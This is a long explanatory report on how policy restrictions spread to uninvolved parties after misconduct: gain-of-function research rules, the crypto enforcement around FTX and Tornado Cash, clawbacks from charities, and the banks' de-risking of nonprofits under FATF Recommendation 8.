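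The main American restriction predates He Jiankui's misconduct and so was not caused by it. Since December 2015, Congress has used its yearly spending laws to bar the FDA from considering any trial that would create a pregnancy from an embryo with a heritable genetic change. The wording also blocks mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty genetic material in an egg so that a mother does not pass on certain severe diseases. Britain had legalized that procedure earlier in 2015. This over-inclusive rule harms American families at risk of these diseases.

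### EcoHealth Alliance and foreign partners

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, studied viruses that pass from animals to people. In 2014 the NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China as a *subaward*. EcoHealth filed one yearly report almost two years late. The government also found that it had not promptly reported an experiment in which a modified virus grew faster than the grant's terms allowed, and that it could not produce the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. EcoHealth disputed parts of this and blamed the NIH's computer system for the late report. In a 2023 audit, the HHS inspector general also faulted the NIH for poor supervision.

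HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and debarred it from federal funding for five years in January 2025. Debarment restricts only the offender, but the NIH also changed the rules for everyone. In 2023 it decided to require every foreign partner on a subaward to give the main grant holder access to its notebooks and data at least once a year. It had first proposed more frequent access but relented after researchers objected. In May 2025 it stopped approving awards that included new foreign subawards until it had another way to fund and track them. By September it had published a new application structure for international collaborations, according to COGR (2025), an association of research institutions.

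The 2023 rule fits the failure, because a funder that cannot see a foreign laboratory's records cannot check what the laboratory did with its money, whether or not the laboratory is honest. The 2025 stop is much harder to justify by EcoHealth's conduct, because it applied equally to a malaria clinic in Kenya with perfect records. The NIH's reasons included national security and the poor tracking of subawards in general, so EcoHealth was at most one of several causes.

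The politics of COVID-19 further complicates the case. The NIH first canceled EcoHealth's grant in April 2020, after the dispute over the pandemic's origin began but before investigators found the reporting failures. Those failures would have broken the grant's terms wherever the pandemic began, and they are not evidence that it began in a laboratory. The Wuhan studies that worried officials used bat viruses only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Public suspicion of EcoHealth nevertheless made it easier to propose limits on similar work by others. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but forbade it to look for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*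 (2026). Researchers objected that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

### The 2025 order

The executive order that President Trump signed on May 5, 2025 grew out of the long argument over gain-of-function research, which COVID-19 had made much fiercer, rather than a new accident. The previous administration had already written a broader policy to replace the 2017 framework. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, that policy was due to take effect on May 6, and institutions had prepared for it. Trump's order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

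NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on June 18, gave grant holders until June 30 to check their own work. NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" or in places with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research. It would accept no requests for exceptions.

The definition was far wider than in 2014. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin, with any of seven outcomes, that could have significant consequences for society. One outcome was making an agent resistant to a useful treatment. Taken literally, that could describe ordinary work on tuberculosis, such as altering a gene in the bacterium to test whether that gene lets it survive a drug.

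The suspensions particularly affected tuberculosis research. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of the disease, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 suspended in July 2025. Twelve of them were listed because of the clause on resistance. Another 172 awards, across all subjects, were being considered for suspension. The group opposes the whole policy, but its count is close to that in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a later article on a Chinese news site, which reported 40 suspensions, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so a laboratory leak would be unlikely to start a sudden pandemic, the main fear behind the 2014 pause.

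Experts at the NIH's infectious disease institute reviewed the projects being considered for the pause and removed those they considered safe, but the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, put them back. The NIH defended him in a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It argued that the order covered any project that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, so the staff had acted "inappropriately" by deciding which ones did. Pausing every doubtful project and reviewing them afterwards can be sensible if the review takes a few weeks, but the suspended projects had no way to get a decision, and the replacement policy missed its deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September.

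### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order. It divides research into four groups.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| *Dangerous gain-of-function*: seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
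| *Potential dangerous gain-of-function*: could potentially lead to one of those outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Allowed if a new independent body finds that it does not belong in the prohibited group |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other international research that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the risk and the institution |

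The seven outcomes now extend to harm to animals and plants. They also include the creation of *mirror organisms*, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Immune systems might be unable to fight these microbes. Purely computational research is generally exempt.

A good argument for the wider definition is that a list of known dangerous pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet. Mirror organisms, for example, would not have appeared on any older list. The drawback is that scientists must instead judge in advance what consequences their work could have for society. Lipsitch, who has spent years asking for stricter rules and cautiously supported the 2025 order, thinks agencies could apply the new policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.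 The microbiology society ASM, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that shutting down such broad categories would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

The penalties encourage cautious universities to flag too much research as dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the university can be punished too. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous. A scientist who wrongly flags a safe project faces only a risk assessment and a review meant to take 90 days. The definitions could limit this excessive flagging, because research has "the potential" for an outcome only if experts would expect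 it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The rules also apply to people who have never worked with a dangerous microbe. Everyone who applies for federal life sciences funding, including an ecologist who counts birds, must state in writing whether the proposed research meets the definitions. Institutions that receive such funding must also report privately funded work that meets the definitions. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the policy has no expiry date.

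NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the 40 projects suspended in 2025 on hold until the independent review body, due by October 18, 2026, and the agencies' detailed guidance, due by November 17, were in place. The projects were still on hold in mid-September, more than a year after the NIH stopped them. Even after the suspension ends, each one must go through the new process.

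### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | How it ended | Relief for the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' own concern | Two kinds of experiment, voluntarily | Under a year for most work | Guidelines graded by risk | Early: most work was never covered |
| Gene therapy, 2000 | A death and broken trial rules at one university | All trials at one institute | The institute never resumed human trials | New monitoring rules for the whole field | Early: trials elsewhere continued |
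| H5N1 flu, 2012 | Publication dispute | Work to make the virus more transmissible, voluntarily | Planned 60 days, took about a year | Researchers resumed work | None needed: participation was voluntary |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories | New funding for certain work on three types of virus | Planned under a year, took 38 months | Review of individual projects | Mixed: 7 studies within two months, 10 of 21 projects in all |
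| Heritable gene editing, 2018 | One scientist's misconduct | Nothing worldwide | None | Chinese criminal law on implanting edited embryos | Early: the law leaves most laboratory research alone |
| Foreign subawards, 2025 | EcoHealth's failures, among other causes | New subawards to all foreign partners | About four months until a new structure appeared | A new application structure | Late: good records did not exempt a partner |
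| Dangerous gain-of-function, 2025 | No single incident; the dispute over COVID-19 | More than 40 awards, about half on tuberculosis | Policy planned in 120 days, took 441; projects still paused in September 2026 | Ban on some work and review of the rest | Late: no exceptions accepted |

Innocent researchers fared best when the drafters of a restriction could describe the dangerous act precisely. "Implanting an edited embryo" is fairly clear, while "disrupting beneficial immunological response" may describe much of ordinary immunology. When the description was imprecise, it mattered who could grant exceptions. In both 2014 and 2025, NIH experts reviewed the projects and judged some safe to continue. The agency acted on those judgments within two months in 2014, but its leadership overruled them in 2025.

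The three pauses that began with a timetable lasted three to six times as long as planned, including the one that scientists ran themselves. A laboratory can usually survive a 60-day delay, but three years is longer than many research contracts, and a young scientist may have left the field by then.

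## How a collapse changes enforcement: crypto after FTX

American regulators made it much harder to run a crypto business between 2022 and 2024, although Congress passed no new crypto law. The SEC sued companies under laws from the 1930s, and bank regulators discouraged banks from dealing in crypto. Much of this crackdown began before FTX failed, although people often date it from the failure.

FTX was an exchange, a company through which customers buy, sell and store digital tokens such as bitcoin. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, let his own trading firm use customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing when FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

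### Restricting an industry without a new law

Anyone who offers a security to the American public must normally register it and disclose certain facts, and an exchange that trades securities must register too. Whether a token is a security usually depends on a 1946 Supreme Court test, which is met when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. When the SEC sues one exchange for listing a token it considers a security, every other exchange that lists the token learns that it could be sued too. A few suits against large companies can therefore affect a whole category, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. A court may eventually reject the SEC's reading of the law, but that can take years.

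Bank supervision attracts less attention. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, share most of the work. If an agency asks a bank to delay a new product, the bank has a strong reason to agree, because the same agency judges whether the bank is sound. The correspondence is confidential, so customers may never learn why the bank turned them away. Crypto companies need bank accounts to pay their staff and hold dollars. Banks can be just as wary of other customers, including charities that work in war zones.

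The table gives the main steps in order, with the date on which the government later reversed each one.

| Date | Step | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The OCC requires national banks to get written clearance before starting crypto activities | March 2025 |
| March 2022 | SEC accounting guidance makes it costly for banks to store customers' crypto | January 2025 |
| March and April 2022 | The FDIC sends its first letter asking a bank to pause, then asks all the banks it supervises to report their crypto plans | March 2025 |
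| August 2022 | The Federal Reserve tells its banks to give notice of crypto activities | April 2025 |
| **November 2022** | **FTX fails** | |
| January 2023 | The three bank regulators issue a joint warning about crypto | April 2025 |
| February 2023 | The exchange Kraken pays $30 million to settle an SEC case and ends a service for American customers | Already settled |
| June 2023 | The SEC sues the exchanges Binance and Coinbase | Coinbase in February 2025, Binance in May 2025 |
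| August 2023 | The Federal Reserve starts a special supervision program for crypto and other new activities | August 2025 |
| November 2023 | The SEC sues Kraken again, over its exchange | March 2025 |

### What FTX started and what it sped up

The FDIC's letters provide the clearest evidence that the crackdown began before the collapse. The agency says it sent 25 of them to 24 banks. *Testimony of Paul Grewal* (2025), by Coinbase's chief legal officer, gives the dates of several. Number 6 is from April 2022, number 18 from August and number 22 from October 17. Another letter, which the FDIC (2025) released, is dated October 21, 2022. If the letters were numbered in date order, as they seem to have been, at least 23 of the 25 went out before FTX failed.

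The SEC's cases show a similar pattern. The figures up to 2024 come from Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, and the last figure comes from Chernin, Moran and Letson's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*.

| Year | SEC crypto enforcement actions |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 29 |
| 2021 | 20 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 47 |
| 2024 | 33 |
| 2025 | 13 |

The number of crypto cases the SEC brought rose by 50 percent in 2022, when FTX was still in business for most of the year, and by 57 percent in 2023. At the 2022 growth rate, the SEC would have brought 45 cases in 2023 instead of 47. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the count gives a suit against Coinbase the same weight as one against a tiny fraud. Still, the figures give little reason to think that FTX caused most of the increase. The SEC had announced in May 2022 that it was expanding its crypto unit, and new staff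 take time to produce cases.

The origins of the best-known suits also predate FTX's collapse. The SEC threatened to sue Coinbase over a planned lending product in 2021. In July 2022 it claimed in an insider trading case that several tokens on Coinbase were securities. Its complaint against Binance covered conduct going back to 2017.

FTX probably had more influence on the bank regulators' tone. Their joint statement of January 3, 2023, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fed, FDIC, OCC Jointly Warn Banks About Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), referred to a year of turmoil in the industry. Later that month the Federal Reserve announced that a bank would very likely be acting unsafely if it issued tokens on an open network. The Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) call this a "sharp pivot" because internal documents, which are not public, show that regulators had spent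 most of 2022 working out how banks could safely take part in *stablecoins*, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The staff also report that the FDIC had withdrawn from joint work on crypto by May 2022, so the agencies had not all been equally open to it.

FTX's collapse does not fully explain this change in enforcement. The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, and two large crypto lenders went bankrupt that July. In September the White House urged agencies to pursue crypto investigations aggressively. FTX's collapse made this existing policy easier to defend. It also discredited a bill Bankman-Fried had promoted, which would have given a regulator other than the SEC authority over tokens such as bitcoin. The bill had been the industry's most promising alternative to SEC enforcement.

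### The regulators' defense

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, argued that he was applying long-standing law to companies that refused to follow it. He pointed out that his predecessor, a Republican appointee, had left him with about 80 crypto cases, and that crypto had made up only 5 to 7 percent of the SEC's enforcement work since 2018.

Cornerstone Research's figures support part of this defense. Of the 125 crypto actions under Gensler, 66 percent alleged fraud, compared with 54 percent under his predecessor. A case against someone who committed fraud is not collateral damage, even if it is part of a wave of cases against the industry. Misconduct also went well beyond FTX. Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking American rules on money laundering and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

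The harder cases are the 42 that did not allege fraud, including those against Kraken and Coinbase. In the first Kraken case, the SEC treated a *staking* service, in which customers lend their tokens to help run a network and receive a share of the rewards, as an unregistered security. Kraken had not stolen anything, and the practical question was whether it could have registered the service.

Bank regulators worried about a different risk, that a panic may lead all of a bank's crypto customers to withdraw their money at once, which can endanger the bank even if every customer is honest. Silvergate, a California bank that served FTX and many of its competitors, lost about two-thirds of its crypto customers' deposits this way in the last three months of 2022 and announced in March 2023 that it would close. The FDIC also found companies falsely telling customers that the government insured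 their money. After demanding that one bankrupt company stop, it sent 11 similar letters to others by June 2023, according to the FDIC inspector general's report *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023).

These are good reasons to limit how much of a bank's funding comes from crypto companies, but much weaker reasons to stop a bank from offering an app that lets its customers buy bitcoin.

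### The industry's complaint

Crypto companies accused the SEC of *regulation by enforcement*, meaning that it punished them for breaking rules it would not explain. Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, said in 2024 that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried."

The courts gave each side some support. In July 2023 a federal judge ruled that Ripple had broken the law when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold the token on exchanges. Buyers on an exchange could not tell whether their money was going to Ripple, so they were not clearly investing in its efforts. It took years of litigation to get a ruling on this distinction, so a company could reasonably have been unsure which sales were legal. But in March 2024 another judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase proceed, so the agency's theory was at least plausible. In January 2025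 an appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained why it refused Coinbase's request to write rules for crypto.

The charge about banks is better documented. The letter of October 21, 2022 concerns a bank that wanted to let its customers buy and sell bitcoin on their phones. Its managers had described the plan to the FDIC in May 2021 and sent more information three times. Seventeen months after the first meeting, the FDIC asked them not to launch the service until it had finished a review. The FDIC sent another letter, which Grewal quotes, to a bank that had exchanged less than $25,000 worth of crypto for digital collectibles, and asked it to buy no more.

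The letters had no end date, which was their worst feature. The inspector general found that the FDIC had not set a deadline for its reviews, explained what would complete one, or assessed how serious the risks were. By January 2023 the FDIC knew of 96 banks that were interested or already active in crypto. When the agency released more documents in February 2025, its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said in a statement that most banks "simply stopped trying". Hill had criticized the policy before he took charge, but the documents support his account of the delays.

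The letters do not fully support the industry's larger claim that regulators ordered banks to close crypto companies' accounts. According to Banking Dive, a trade publication, regulators used the letters to tell banks to pause their own crypto products but did not expressly order them to drop crypto companies as customers. The FDIC came closest to such an order in May 2023, when it sent a letter telling a bank not to open an account for holding a stablecoin's reserves. In their joint statement of January 2023, regulators said that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer, though a banker who had received a pause letter would have had trouble believing this.

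Some companies did lose their accounts. In June 2023, Anchorage Digital, a crypto company with a federal bank charter, got 30 days' notice from the bank it had used for more than two years. The bank said it was uncomfortable with the transactions of Anchorage's crypto clients. However, the OCC had faulted Anchorage's controls against money laundering the year before. Nobody has a reliable total for such closures. The House committee's staff put it at 30 or more, but their source is a podcast interview with Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in crypto. The head of the OCC (2025) endorsed the staff's report in December 2025, but he was a Trump appointee and not an independent judge of the previous administration.

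### Tornado Cash and the people who write software

Payments on the Ethereum network are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see what that person receives and spends. Tornado Cash is free, open-source software that makes payments harder to trace. Users pay tokens into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an observer cannot easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. This is useful both to people who want to donate to a cause privately and to thieves who want to hide where their money came from.

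In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use the software. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. But $7 billion was roughly all the money that had ever passed through the software, and the analytics company Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion of it to crime. The sanctions came three months before FTX failed and were a response to theft by a foreign government, so they date from the same period as the FTX crackdown but had a different cause.

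The sanctions were unusual because they covered computer programs as well as people. Nobody, including their developers, could change or switch off the main programs once they were running. GitHub, which hosted the code, removed it and suspended the developers' accounts, although the Treasury later said Americans could still read, discuss and teach the code.

Governments then prosecuted Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev within days of the sanctions, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Two years later a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering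 and breaking sanctions.

The software's developers are a doubtful example of collateral damage, since prosecutors argued that they knew about the North Korean money, ran the website through which most people used the software, and profited from it. The clearer victims are users with lawful reasons for privacy and programmers who write similar tools without running a service. These programmers had to wonder whether they could be held responsible for whatever strangers did with their code. The IRS used a comparable argument, though with a tax bill at stake rather than the more serious threat of prison, when it refused charity status to open-source groups because anyone could use their software for any purpose.

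Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over the sanctions, and Coinbase paid for the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the users. The law lets the Treasury block the property of foreigners, and the court held that a program nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. His statement may reassure other programmers, but a future administration could take a different view.

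### Charities that had taken FTX's money

Bankman-Fried and his colleagues were major donors to work on reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. Their Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, had committed about $160 million in grants by that September. Its staff resigned together the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some groups lost money they had counted on, and then faced demands to return money they had already received.

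Bankruptcy law allows a failed company's managers to recover certain payments for its creditors. They can generally reclaim a gift made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was insolvent at the time, even if the recipient knew of no fraud. State laws often reach back further. A supplier who sold the company something in good faith at a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity gives nothing of equal value in return. Federal law protects many donations by individuals from such claims, but not donations by companies.

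Suppose a charity received $1 million and spent $800,000 of it on salaries before the bankruptcy. It could owe the full $1 million with only $200,000 of the grant left, and would have to cover the rest with money that donors gave for something else.

| Recipient | Amount from FTX and related donors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, which housed several charities in the effective altruism movement | $26.8 million in 2022 | Agreed in December 2023 to repay all of it |
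| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million in 2022 | FTX's new managers asked the bankruptcy court in October 2023 for power to demand its records |
| ProPublica, a news organization | $1.6 million | Said in December 2022 that it would return the money |
| Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit | $1.25 million | Said in November 2022 that it would return the money |
| Metropolitan Museum of Art | $550,000 in 2022 | Agreed in June 2023 to repay all of it |

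None of these recipients took part in the fraud, but the case for repayment was strong. The money may well have come from customers' deposits, and customers who had lost their savings had a better claim to it than the charities did. When the charities agreed to repay, they could not have known that FTX's managers would recover enough to pay most creditors about 119 percent of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. About $1.3 billion of the recovered money came from selling FTX's shares in the AI company Anthropic.

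These demands went only to organizations that had taken FTX's money, including a museum and a newsroom as well as AI safety groups, so they were not a category-wide rule. The AI safety field suffered more than museums did because it had fewer large donors. Misconduct by one major donor can therefore harm the field even if no regulator reacts.

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump promised crypto companies during his 2024 campaign that he would end the crackdown. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, five weeks after he took office, and its cases against Kraken and Binance soon afterwards. It began 13 crypto actions that year, five of them before Gensler left. The total was the lowest since 2017, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*.

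The bank regulators withdrew their guidance between March and August 2025. They also stopped judging banks on "reputational risk", the danger that a customer might make a bank look bad. Critics thought this standard gave officials an excuse to object to any unpopular business. That August, Trump ordered regulators not to encourage banks to refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

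Congress made one part of the change permanent with the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, 2025. The act lets companies issue stablecoins under federal supervision if they hold safe assets worth at least as much as their tokens, publish what those assets are, and run anti-money-laundering programs. It replaced a policy of discouraging the activity with conditions that an honest company could meet.

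A wider law has been harder to pass. The CLARITY Act would divide authority over tokens between the SEC and the commodity markets regulator, which would settle many of the questions in the exchange cases. The House passed a version in July 2025. On September 13, 2026, Senate Republicans released a revised 635-page text as their final offer. *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (Ng, 2026) reports that it changed the rules on officials' own involvement in crypto and the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act provisions, which cover software developers who do not control customers' money. Two days later the bill failed a procedural vote (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026).

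The CLARITY Act was still pending in mid-November. Daodu (2026) reports in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a sponsor, thought the text now closed a loophole that had worried Democrats. The current text will expire on January 3, 2027. Passage before then is possible but unlikely, according to an industry study summarized in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026). One crypto executive expects the bill to stay stalled until 2028, according to *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (EconoTimes, 2026).

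### What reversed it

The election best explains when regulators changed their approach. No court had dismissed the cases against Coinbase, Kraken or Binance, and the SEC dropped them only after its leadership changed. The bank guidance also stayed in place until the new appointees arrived.

Courts mattered more where the government had gone beyond its powers. They rejected the Tornado Cash sanctions, and in November 2024 a district court struck down an SEC rule that could have forced many crypto traders to register as dealers. Courts also made the pause letters public. Coinbase requested them in November 2023 through a research company, which sued when the FDIC refused. The FDIC then released copies with so much blacked out that the judge doubted its good faith. The effort took more than a year and did not restore anyone's bank account, but it gave the new administration evidence for a change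 it already wanted to make.

The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of the election because the industry spent so much on the campaigns. Fairshake, a group of political funds financed mainly by crypto companies, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional races. That money appears to have won the industry attention and some votes, and it probably helped to pass the stablecoin law, which many Democrats supported. But in August 2026 Democrats still delayed a Senate vote on the CLARITY Act that the industry badly wanted. *Crypto Democrats Are Ghosting the Industry* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes the industry's alliance with moderate Democrats as strained.

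A small group could not have done most of this, such as paying for a year of litigation over documents or offering a presidential candidate an organized bloc of donors. The charities had no comparable relief, and Effective Ventures repaid everything. Official watchdogs cost the affected groups nothing but have limited power. The FDIC accepted its inspector general's recommendations in October 2023 and promised to act by January 2024, but according to Grewal, it still had not done so in February 2025.

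A group without money has the best chance of overturning a rule when someone richer wants the same thing. The six Tornado Cash users won because Coinbase, which had its own reasons to challenge the sanctions, helped them. Such help lasts only as long as the interests coincide. A wealthy company would have little reason to oppose a rule that restricts only a nonprofit, and it might even welcome one that kept independent critics away from its products.

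## How banks and online platforms widen a restriction

A bank can close a charity's account, and a social network can cut off a researcher's access, even when no law or regulator requires it. Such overcompliance can make business sense even when it harms other people far more than it benefits the company.

Suppose a bank earns $500 a year from a charity that works near a terrorist group. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the group gets some of the charity's money and a regulator fines the bank $10 million.

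expected penalty = 1/10,000 × $10,000,000 = $1,000

The bank closes the charity's account because keeping it would cost $500 a year on average, even though the charity is 99.99 percent likely to cause no trouble. The bank would keep the account if the chance of a fine were below 1 in 20,000. It would also keep a larger, equally risky charity that brought in $5,000 a year, so small charities are the most likely to lose their accounts.

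Careful checks may not be enough for a charity to keep its account, because they can cost the bank more than the account earns. If the bank could remove the risk by spending $700 a year on investigating the charity's local partners, it would still lose $200. In a letter, the Wolfsberg Group (2023), an association of large banks, defends this reasoning, calling it prudent to consider the cost of managing a risk before accepting a customer. The group also says that most nonprofits pose little or no risk of financing terrorism, so a bank may refuse a charity even if it believes the risk is low.

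The bank's calculation leaves out the people the charity helps. If the account lets the charity deliver $200,000 worth of medicine a year, the harm from closing it could far exceed the $500 the bank saves. Banks used similar reasoning when they closed crypto companies' accounts, but charities had already been dealing with it for two decades.

### From an international standard to a closed account

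The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, took on terrorist financing within months of the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to *FATF's Recommendation 8*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, al-Qaeda had raised substantial funds by infiltrating poorly supervised charities, mostly in the Gulf, and had also run charities of its own. FATF responded by calling nonprofits "particularly vulnerable" to such abuse and giving them their own standard, now known as Recommendation 8. The label covered all nonprofits, from village choirs to relief agencies in war zones.

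FATF's recommendations are not legally binding, but its evaluators rate how well countries follow them. FATF can place a country with poor ratings on its "grey list" for closer monitoring. According to an International Monetary Fund paper cited in *The Future of FATF Recommendation 8* (van Broekhoven, Goswami and colleagues, 2023), grey-listing reduces payments into a country from the rest of the world by 7 to 10 percent. Governments therefore try hard to please the evaluators.

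Until 2016, a country could improve its rating by passing stricter laws on nonprofits, whatever its record on human rights. By 2012, Tunisia and Egypt had better scores on Recommendation 8 than Norway, despite their histories of dictatorship. A 2015 study counted more than 150 security measures that restricted nonprofits' work in various countries. Some limited foreign funding, and others added paperwork that businesses did not face.

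The suspicion then spread to banks through regulators' manuals, staff training and the software that flags risky customers. An employee who follows the software's warning may never have heard of FATF. Van Broekhoven and colleagues wrote their study for an organization that campaigns on this issue, but the banks' own letter supports the study's main point that the sector as a whole is low-risk. Van Broekhoven and colleagues also cite a World Bank paper, which found that financial intelligence, rather than supervision of nonprofits, had uncovered terrorist financing in the sector.

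A survey by the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits affected by counterterrorism rules, found that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services. ACAMS Today, a magazine for financial crime specialists, has more detail.

| Problem | Share of US nonprofits working abroad |
|---|---|
| Any difficulty with financial services | About 67% |
| Delayed transfers, some for several months | 37% |
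| Higher fees | About 33% |
| An account closed or refused | More than 15% |
| Difficulties constantly or regularly | 15% |

The survey did not measure what caused the problems, so it cannot show how many resulted from Recommendation 8. Banks also delay transfers because of sanctions or ordinary mistakes. A broad count of problems can be misleading. In a later British survey, Civil Society's *Over 90% of charities experienced banking issues in past two years* (2024), 92 percent of 1,907 respondents reported a problem, but the most common one was changing who could sign for an account. The American figures on closures and delays are better evidence of overcompliance than the overall figure of two-thirds.

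Some banks also appear to have been more suspicious of some nonprofits than others. RUSI notes that British banks had closed the accounts of Muslim nonprofits and their leaders over the previous decade.

### Rewriting Recommendation 8

According to RUSI, nonprofits took almost ten years to work out what was causing their problems. Charities could see that their banks had become harder to deal with, but they had little reason to connect this with a standard written by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris. Nonprofits formed the Global NPO Coalition on FATF around 2012 to lobby FATF directly.

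FATF's timeline, *Non-profit organisations*, lists a 2014 study of how terrorists abuse nonprofits, followed by public consultations in 2015 and 2016. In 2016, after persistent lobbying by the coalition, FATF removed the phrase "particularly vulnerable". In the new text, it acknowledged that not all nonprofits were at risk and told countries to regulate them according to their risk.

Banks did not change their habits after two words were deleted from the standard. Participants at a 2023 conference in Bonn reported that banks were still dropping nonprofits instead of managing the risk, according to the Charity & Security Network. By then, many countries had written the old suspicion of nonprofits into law and banks had built it into their systems, and it remained in both after the deletion.

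In 2021, FATF began reviewing the harm done by its standards, and in November 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 again. Countries must now identify which organizations meet FATF's definition of a nonprofit, assess their risks, and take "focused, proportionate and risk-based measures". For example, a country that finds a danger only among charities sending cash to a war zone could ask those charities for better records, but it should leave a local sports club alone. If nonprofits' own controls are good enough, the authorities need not add more. Under the revision, nonprofits should not have the same duty as banks to report financial crime. RUSI reports that the revision also excludes research and advocacy organizations from the definition.

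The coalition also contributed to this revision. Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *FATF Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and Best Practices Paper* (2023) reports that much of the advice from the coalition's members went into the accompanying guidance. At the members' insistence, the guidance includes examples of what governments should not do. These examples help a charity arguing with its own government, because a general call for proportionate measures leaves more room for dispute.

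The banks' association supported the revision but also asked FATF to require nonprofits to assess their own risks and design controls, with national authorities enforcing the requirement. This could make banks more willing to accept charities as customers, but it would shift much of the cost to organizations that often have no compliance staff.

A Dutch arrangement may do more to change a bank's calculation. After talks between the government, banks and charities, the Dutch Banking Association published common standards for dealing with nonprofits, and the bank ABN AMRO built a portal to help them open accounts and make transfers. If standard checks cut the $700 cost in the earlier example to $200, the bank would earn $300 a year by keeping the charity as a customer. Available reports on the Dutch work don't include the number of accounts it saved.

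### Governments that over-apply the standard on purpose

The coalition warned in 2023 that clearer wording would not stop "wilful misinterpretation". A government that wants to silence its critics may understand the standard and still use it as an excuse. In 2022 Nicaragua claimed to be following FATF's standards when it passed a financial crime law that gave it new powers to close nonprofits working on democracy and human rights. Amnesty International accused India of similar abuse in 2023.

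A RUSI paper calls for FATF to penalize governments that do this. FATF has since created ways for nonprofits to give evidence to its evaluators and to report misuse of its standards. These could help if FATF acts on the complaints, but a government facing a poor rating for weak controls may still find it safer to be too strict.

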